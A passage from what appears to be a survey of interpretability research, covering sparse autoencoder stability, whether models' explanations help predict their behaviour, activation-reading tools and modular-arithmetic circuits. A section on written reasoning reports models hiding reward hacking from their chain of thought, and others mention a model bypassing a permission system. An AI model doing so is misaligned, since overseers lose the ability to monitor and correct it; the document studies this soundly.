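- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, someone reports a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model computes what the probe detects.

Random networks mainly help with the mismatch, and ordinary statistics with estimation error. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of these problems and traces it to two sources. One is underspecification, where the data are too limited to distinguish between explanations. This is common with probes, such as those in section 3 that mixed up food and service. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several causes that are each enough to produce the output, as in the invented XOR network. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery.

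The paper proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate model, a simple stand-in that answers questions about the network. Researchers would state which questions they care about and how much weight each one gets ($\mu$), which explanations they allow ($\mathcal{E}$) and how they measure mistakes ($D$). The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

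The explanation is identifiable if only one member of $\mathcal{E}$ has the smallest error. If several are tied, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to return. IIA fits this scheme because it is 1 minus the error when the questions are swaps. Researchers could choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but they would at least have to say which ones.

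### Do sparse autoencoders agree with each other?

A sparse autoencoder starts with random weights, so researchers can retrain it from a different start and see whether it finds the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this test, with the model, the data and the order of the data kept the same. Paulo and Belrose paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the directions for detecting the feature and for writing it back both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. The autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their features for Pythia-160M and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, though the Llama autoencoders were also larger. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in one appeared in none of the others.

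Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. So a good description doesn't guarantee that a second autoencoder would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that these features are a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Patrick Leask and colleagues had reached a similar view after finding that the features changed with the size of the autoencoder, and that a further autoencoder could split them into more specific ones.

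Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Pythia and Llama, because the models differ and a feature here only had to match in its writing direction. With more training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

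The unstable features also mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many because they were active less often. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features are just noise. Individual unstable features rarely reappear in another autoencoder, but the space they span in one is a good approximation of the space they span in another. This is somewhat like two people describing locations on the same flat field, one measuring north and east and the other measuring north-east and south-east. In an artificial dataset with 20 features confined to a plane, autoencoders found the plane but usually disagreed about the directions within it.

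However, the shared space in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of around 60 per cent of the whole activation space, so we would expect a good deal of overlap by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their artificial example shows how instability can arise, not that all unstable features arise this way.

Stability is a useful check on labels. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights still produced some features whose labels predicted their activity well, but most of the stable features disappeared. However, a stable feature may not be one the model uses. In Apollo Research's example from section 3, the model reads colour and shape separately, but every autoencoder might learn "red square" and "blue circle", so repeating the training would reproduce the same mistake.

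### Limiting the maps

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In their Pythia experiment, the rotation's IIA rose as the model learned the task, as we would hope if the map measures something in the model. But this reply depends on models storing the relevant information in straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes don't, including the number helix from section 6. The IIA of rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even rotations may partly learn the task themselves.

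Another option is to limit which algorithms researchers consider. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends taking them from linguistics, such as rules about which vowels can appear together in a word. This gives researchers a reason to test one algorithm before another. But linguists developed these rules to describe human languages, and a model might produce the same words in some other way.

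### Simpler explanations and better experiments

Preferring simple explanations rules out some of the competing ones. "Not $p$" is simpler than "$q$ and not $p$", so we can drop the second reading of that gate without losing anything. But the two circuits in the invented XOR network are equally simple, since each has two neurons. The other explanatory virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, such as being hard to vary, may let us choose between some equally simple explanations, but they can't do so in every case.

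*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this with an even smaller network. The network copies its input $X$ to two neurons, $P$ and $Q$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. "The output comes from $P$" and "the output comes from $Q$" both fit every input. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ leaves the network unchanged, so any preference for one explanation over the other must be arbitrary.

Interventions can distinguish between these explanations. If we set $P$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only $Q$ mattered. Setting $Q$ to 1 refutes the claim that only $P$ matters. The only explanation left is that the network uses both. The same approach works on the XOR network. When A is 0 and B is 1, switching off "at least one" lowers the total from 4 to 3, and switching off "only B" lowers it to 2. The output is 1 in both cases, so neither algorithm fully explains the network.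 The completeness test from section 6 would have revealed this too.

Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, so we need a magnet to tell them apart. In a large model, it is hard to know what test would distinguish the explanations. Swapping activations does so in these small examples, but both algorithms passed that test perfectly in the network that Méloux and colleagues trained. Some differences may also not be worth looking for. We could force $p$ and $q$ to 0 to see what the final gate does, but the answer wouldn't help explain any output the network normally produces.

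### Is there one true algorithm?

Realists about mechanisms think that a network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers try to discover. Non-identifiability doesn't refute this view. In the invented XOR network, it is a fact that both routes run, even though two common tests don't reveal it. But realists need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so they have more reason than anyone to worry when several candidate algorithms pass the same tests.

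Pluralists accept several explanations as true, which is easy to defend when the explanations differ in their level of detail. If different heads take over a task during training, as in the studies that Hu and colleagues cite, "the model finds the name that isn't repeated" could remain true while a list of the responsible heads went out of date. Someone who prefers the general description can also accept the list.

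It is harder to defend when two explanations answer the same question at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but always make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network likewise made the same predictions about every possible intervention, there would be little reason to insist on choosing between them.

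Most rival explanations in interpretability have only agreed on the tests that someone has run. The choice between the two XOR algorithms can matter even to a pragmatist, who judges an explanation by its usefulness and might accept either because both predict every output. Suppose an engineer wants the network to stop outputting 1 when only B is 1. An engineer who believes that the network computes "only A or only B" would expect deleting the "only B" neuron to work, but the output will still be 1 because the other route is enough to produce it.

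## Do explanations help anyone predict what the model will do?

The engineer in section 7 wrongly predicted the effect of deleting a neuron because the explanation they believed was incomplete. A good explanation should help people predict what the model will do, so researchers can test one by checking whether people who have it make better predictions than people who don't.

### Forecasting with and without an explanation

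Suppose a language model reads a description of a patient, answers that the patient has heart disease, and gives the patient's age as the main reason. An observer then has to predict the model's answer for a much younger patient who is otherwise the same. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how much it helps an observer make predictions like this one. The observer is usually another language model, which can make thousands of predictions.

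To find out what the explanation adds, the observer makes each forecast twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Both times, the observer knows the original question and the model's answer to it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the two accuracies into a normalized simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

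If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08/0.30, so the explanation closes about 27 per cent of the gap between the observer's initial accuracy and a perfect score. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the forecasts worse. Denamganaï's measure in section 4 has the same form.

The gain from an explanation is the number of forecasts it corrects minus the number it makes wrong. If an observer gets 30 forecasts in 100 wrong without the explanation and 22 wrong with it, the explanation may have corrected 8 and made none wrong, or corrected 20 and made 12 wrong.

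### What models reveal about their own decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues took their questions from seven datasets. Six contain records of people such as patients, employees and bank customers, which they turned into short descriptions with a yes-or-no question. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about who should die in a road accident. To keep the altered questions realistic, the researchers mostly used other real records that differed from the original in one or two features.

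One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five models, four of them also among the 18, served as observers and predicted the tested models' answers. Every model's explanations of its own answers reduced the observers' errors, by between 11 and 37 per cent. The largest reduction came from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 70 to 81 per cent. Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no such trend.

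To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Averaged over each family's three best models, the gains were 30 to 36 per cent with the models' own explanations and 28 to 33 per cent with the substitutes. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

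Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is consistent, but the substitute explanations still provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a reasonable account of why any model would give that answer. The explanations may still be true, since models trained on similar text may well give a patient's age a similar weight.

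For between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong forecast after reading them. The researchers call these explanations egregiously unfaithful, but the explanations didn't cause all of the errors, because the count includes cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway.

In one of the worst cases, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a car should continue straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. That broke its stated principle, but both answers are consistent with sparing the women. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6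 per cent, compared with 43 per cent on questions about diabetes.

Models are bad at identifying which changes to an input would alter their answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to edit a description so that they would have answered differently. The edits nearly always worked, but they were much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to edit the description of a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it often chose the largest house allowed, with four floors and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, most edits were too small to work. On questions about income, the share of edits that altered the answer fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

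A patient who is told "I would have predicted low risk if your blood pressure were 110" might reach 110 and still get the same prediction.

### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

A table of patients has only a few features that could matter, but almost anything in a long conversation might affect a model's response. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, developed a system called CHIVE to find causes in conversations like these. It works in four steps:

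1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out behaviour that seems unexpected.
3. An agent tests possible causes by editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

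In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies `max` by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds `min`. So `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

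The agent also tested rival explanations. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible. A comment explaining what the two parameters do reduced the error rate only to 73 per cent. With parameters named `upper` and `lower`, Gemma still made errors 57 per cent of the time, which supports the idea that names suggesting a range misled it.

Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits and don't assume that explanations like this one are correct, even though they are often convincing. From each investigation they wrote up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims aren't easy to spot, because they come from edits that the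 agent had selected as worth trying.

### Three tools against the transcript

The researchers used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations: sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), both described in section 4, and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A strong model read the conversation and a claim, and could consult one of the tools up to five times. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. For comparison, it also made estimates from the conversation alone.

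These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Forecaster | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the forecasters, and two of the tools made Gemini's forecasts considerably worse. The tools also didn't help when Karvonen and colleagues tried them on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or allowed more consultations. They also ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to look for better prompts and settings, without success.

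The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely said that the first caused the second. The NLA descriptions that the forecaster chose to read stated the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the transcript showed.

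When the NLA changed the forecaster's prediction, the prediction usually shifted towards the edit having no effect. As a result, accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

Sometimes the descriptions did help. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program that can't generate text as the best choice for building a chatbot. The forecaster had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if reminded that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished programs that can generate text from those that can't, so the forecaster correctly concluded that the reminder wouldn't work.

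In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the forecaster wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a famous streamer itself. The forecaster had leaned towards the right answer when it had only the transcript.

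Similar tools have helped researchers find secret words and hidden motives that they had trained into a model (section 4). In those tests, the secret stands out because it can appear in the activations even though nothing in the prompt is about it. The causes in CHIVE, however, are in the prompt, so we expect the activations to carry information about them whether or not they affect the response.

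People who defend NLAs often say NLAs are meant to suggest explanations for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases where an NLA had done this, including the faulty training data from section 4 that made a model answer English prompts in other languages. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without the activations, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier.

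### How far does the negative result go?

The forecasters could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out steering and patching because these would come close to running the experiment whose result the forecasters were meant to predict. The result therefore doesn't count against interventions, or against circuits, which weren't tested. The researchers suggest that activations alone may not show cause and effect, or that they do but current tools fail to detect it.

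The test also differs from how companies use these tools. Anyone who can run the model can check a CHIVE claim by editing the prompt. In its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, Anthropic mostly uses the tools for questions that are much harder to check. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say that complicated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have clearer internal representations than a simple coding mistake. But they add that failure on the simple cases is not an encouraging sign for the hard ones.

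System cards also tend to describe what a model believed instead of what would have changed its behaviour. For example, one reports that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. The blog post points out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. The post recommends treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention, and saying which conclusions a reader could have reached from the transcript alone.

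### Training a model to forecast itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to train Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to answer yes or no to tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour. Both became much better at judging new claims, including claims about conversations from a different source. They also became better at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer, although the training had included no such questions. On new claims, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the transcript.

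After training on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. Both models had probably learned from the training how Qwen tends to behave, so these results don't show that the models had learned to introspect.

Asking the models to explain their behaviour in words worked less well. Before training, their explanations didn't help any of five observer models judge the claims. After the models were trained on CHIVE's explanations, their own explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with specific suggestions that were often wrong.

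Karvonen and colleagues think the difference in tasks may explain why explanations brought no benefit before training but produced gains of 11 to 37 per cent on the tables of patients and employees. This seems likely. A model asked about heart disease probably relies on the things a doctor would mention, so a sensible explanation will often be right. CHIVE selects behaviour because it is unexpected, so a sensible-sounding explanation is much more likely to be wrong.

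### Does the written reasoning contain the reason?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can influence the answer, because it becomes input for the rest of the model's output. It can still leave out whatever determined the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that models rarely mentioned the cues even when these had changed their answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that tests like this will become less useful as the cues stop changing better models' answers.

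Small models still usually leave out of their explanations a cue that influenced their answers. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when Eftekharizadeh asked four models to explain their answers afterwards, three mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases and the fourth in 6.4 per cent.

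When an explanation doesn't mention the cue, the computation that produced the explanation may not have used the cue, or it may have used the cue without this showing in the text. Eftekharizadeh tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the models' activations along a direction that encoded the cue. In the most promising case, this affected the explanation, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels had 61 to 76 per cent as much effect, so the experiments don't settle the question.

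Written reasoning can also be misleading when nobody has planted anything. Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. One prompt asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14, and the model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, reasoning that it had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's fame may have played some part, but the reasoning didn't mention its position on the list, which made most of the difference.

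Training can make such omissions more common. Google describes an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

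At the end of the first run, the model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks. But someone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have concluded that hacking was decreasing when it was increasing.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a related effect from a different penalty, which discouraged a model from drifting too far from its original outputs. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the task, presumably because such reasoning was closer to what it had written before training.

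Written reasoning can still help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues gave observers the Qwen 3 models' reasoning instead of the models' explanations, and it improved their predictions, though less than the explanations did. The reasoning was about five times as long, so the useful parts may have been harder to find.

### When forecasts and explanations come apart

A model trained on CHIVE's claims can forecast the effect of renaming a parameter about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, even though it answers only "yes" or "no". Good forecasts therefore don't require an explanation that anyone can read.

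Testing altered inputs is still stricter than testing ordinary forecasts, because it would expose a false cause such as the British spelling in section 2. But editing prompts can't settle every question about causes. The explanation "The names `max` and `min` mislead Gemma" correctly predicts what renaming them will do, but it doesn't identify which components respond to the names. Karvonen and colleagues make no claims about the model's internal computation or its training.

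The result of a test also depends on which changes the researchers choose. In the `randomNum` case, renaming either parameter alone removed most of the errors. Someone who renamed only `max` might have concluded that it was the whole cause, when the error mostly depended on both names appearing together. Mayne, Kang and colleagues criticise earlier tests for changing only one thing at a time, which can miss combinations like this.

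A changed question can also test something the explanation doesn't cover. In an example from earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The observer must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. The explanation may be accurate, but it doesn't include the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

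*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) points out that an explanation can depend on whether researchers delete a word, cover it with underscores or replace it with a synonym. The same prompt can also produce different responses on different runs, so the paper recommends comparing how likely the behaviour is before and after the change. Gemma, for example, described the function correctly in 4 of 30 responses even with the original names, so a single correct response after the renaming would have proved very little.

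How much an explanation improves predictions also depends on who reads it. A programmer who notices straight away that the names `max` and `min` are misleading will predict Gemma's mistake without help, so an explanation that points to the names adds nothing, even though it is true. Someone who has never programmed may not learn anything from it either, because they don't know what a parameter is.

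An explanation that is often true can still be uninformative. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 another model's verdicts on whether people had behaved badly, each given after a user had stated an opinion. Every verdict agreed with the user, but the opinion had changed the verdict in only half of the cases. When asked why the model had reached each verdict, Opus cited the user's opinion every time. It was right half the time, but a reader could not tell from its answers which verdicts the opinion had changed.

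## How far should an explanation reach beyond the cases it came from?

"The names `max` and `min` misled Gemma" explains a mistake about one script. The same explanation might also hold for other scripts with those names, for requests to write such a function instead of explaining one, and perhaps even for a second Gemma trained from a different random start or for Llama. These are four kinds of generality: over inputs, over phrasings and tasks, over training runs, and over models. An explanation can have one kind without the others, and the clearest evidence of this comes from networks small enough to understand almost completely.

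### Adding on a clock

Modular addition is like adding hours on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, except that the numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed number $P$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition with $P = 113$, then worked out its method from its weights and activations.

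The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. For each number $a$ it computes $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$ and the whole number $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. It then combines the two inputs:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ the score

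$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

We can add ten and four this way on an ordinary clock, where $P = 12$, $k = 1$ and each hour is 30 degrees. Ten is at 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.866. Four is at 120 degrees, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.866. The first two formulas give

$$(0.5)(-0.5) - (-0.866)(0.866) = 0.5$$
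$$(-0.866)(-0.5) + (0.5)(0.866) = 0.866$$

The answer 2 is at 60 degrees, so its score is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.866 \times 0.866 = 1$. The answer 3 scores 0.866, and the answer 8, directly opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle and a single value of $k$, the closest wrong answers score almost as much as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the right one scores 1. If all five values counted equally, that wrong answer would total about 1.4 and the right one 5.

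This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else from its scores reduced its loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70 per cent. The explanation covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers, although the network had trained on only 30 per cent of them.

### What the algorithm revealed about training

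The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on those other pairs then rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement, which researchers call "grokking", looks like a sudden discovery.

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on its training data without them. Both measures began to change long before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, it gradually built the trigonometric method. Weight decay, a pressure in training towards smaller weights, then removed the memorised answers, and the jump followed. If this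 account is right, networks should not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, and in the team's experiments they didn't.

So an explanation of the trained network also helped to explain how it had learned. But the measures depend on the final frequencies, so researchers can use them only after training. Nanda and colleagues say they could not predict when the jump would happen.

The measures also don't transfer easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure tracks progress well in modular addition and a different one does in modular multiplication. The method transfers better between some kinds of network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) found that networks whose weights can take only two or three values learn algorithms for modular addition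 similar to those of ordinary networks, though noise makes them harder to read.

### The same task, another algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method when they changed the number of layers, the amount of training data and $P$, but this did not show that small transformers in general do modular addition this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with $P = 59$ and found that some used a different algorithm. They called the earlier algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

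The Pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 1, 8 + 6 and 9 + 5 all come to 2, and the midpoints of these pairs all lie on one straight line through the centre. Pairs with a different sum have their midpoints on a different line, so the line gives the answer. The score for $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

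The Clock's score has only the second part. The Pizza's extra factor is 0.87 for 8 and 6, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre. Every answer to 10 + 4 therefore scores 0, and the Pizza fails on a sum that the Clock gets right.

Zhong and colleagues kept one of a network's circles at a time and removed the rest to see which algorithm the network used. In a network whose attention they had fixed to treat all positions equally, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula 75 per cent. With one circle, the network got 33 per cent of sums right, and it got none right when the two numbers differed by particular amounts, as the Pizza formula predicts. The whole network got every sum right because it had several circles that failed on different sums.

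The Clock networks were also always right, so nobody could have told the two kinds apart from their answers alone. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of learned attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in circles by the researchers' strict test.

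The Clock and the Pizza each explain some networks well and are false of others, whereas the rival explanations in section 7 compete to explain a single network. A broader explanation, that the network puts the numbers on a circle and finds the sum from their positions, covers both, but it still leaves out most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else they learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models use what they call a bag of heuristics, rather than a single algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

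One neuron in Llama 3 8B is very active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. When the answer is 158, each of these neurons adds a little to its score, and together they make it the most likely answer. Claude also combines partial clues when it adds 36 and 59 by a rough route and an exact one (section 6).

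For each operation, 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of these 3,200 neurons to patterns the researchers had defined. About 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation weren't important for the other three, so a list made for addition would only partly cover subtraction.

The description "it adds up many small rules" holds more widely than a list of the neurons that implement those rules. In Pythia, the set of neurons changed during training, so an early list would have gone out of date. But at every stage the researchers checked, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a prompt reduced accuracy almost to zero. The description was therefore true throughout that period, and it was true in all four models.

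### Is a long list an explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that interpretability can turn into cataloguing. They compare researchers who count and sort a model's features to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. The same complaint may seem to apply to a list of 3,200 neurons, especially next to a one-line formula.

But the list is much shorter than a table of answers. Llama 3 8B represents every number from 0 to 1,000 as one token, and a table would need about 500,000 entries to cover the additions with results in that range. Unlike a table, the list can also be used to predict which neurons matter for a new prompt. Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons using only the numbers in a prompt and its correct result, and ablating them reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of other heuristic neurons.

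The list explains mistakes less well. The researchers expected prompts that the model got wrong to match fewer heuristics, but on average they matched more. The heuristic neurons did give the right answer slightly less total support on those prompts, but that is close to saying that the model was wrong because the right answer scored too low. To explain a particular mistake, we would need to know why those neurons gave too little support on that prompt.

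I think the list does explain the model's correct answers, since for any sum we need only the rules that apply to it, and we can check them by removing their neurons. How well it explains them depends partly on the researchers' choice of categories. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covered, so even a correctly classified neuron may break its rule fairly often. Ablating all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the matching prompts by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent. Some neurons didn't respond when they should have, and other rules still supported the right answer.

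### When the inputs change

An explanation can fail on new inputs because the original inputs couldn't distinguish it from another explanation, like the rivers and France in section 2. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article "el" might respond to men or to doctors, so we would need to test a sentence such as one about a female doctor to find out whether the model guesses gender from a profession.

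They also describe a real case where a refusal feature found using chat text failed to generalise when the same model read ordinary web pages. The name circuit in section 6 had a similar gap, since the original analysis didn't cover texts that repeat both names. Neither case proves that the original finding was wrong about the inputs it was based on, but anyone who wanted to use the refusal feature to monitor a model reading web pages would need to test it on web pages first.

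### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar prompts

Knowing a mechanism can also help us predict when a model will stop giving right answers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two others. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted very well whether the model's answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.955, but this fell to 0.627, not much better than guessing, when they changed the currency format.

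Their best method checks whether the model still computes the intermediate results it needs. When the model gets the task with Mary and John right, it works out whether the name it needs comes first or second. The researchers can check its answer to an unfamiliar sentence without knowing the right answer. They take the part of the activation that carries this position and copy it into sentences the model is known to handle. If the model then picks the name in the matching position, it probably used its usual method on the unfamiliar sentence too, so its answer there is more likely to be right.

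On the price task, this method scored 0.907 with the original currency format and 0.856 with the new one. On the name task with names from another language, it predicted whether the model's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten tests with changed prompts. Unlike the tools in section 8 that didn't help forecasters, it changes activations as well as reading them, and it starts from a mechanism that researchers have already tested.

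It does less well when nobody knows much about the mechanism. On ordinary prompts from MMLU, an exam that covers subjects from algebra to law, it scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810. These questions have little in common except the multiple-choice format. Huang and colleagues also found early-layer states that strongly affected the answer but hardly helped to predict mistakes. The model probably computes these states correctly whether or not it answers correctly. So a state can be a cause of the model's answers in general without explaining why some of them are wrong.

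### Turning an explanation into a proof

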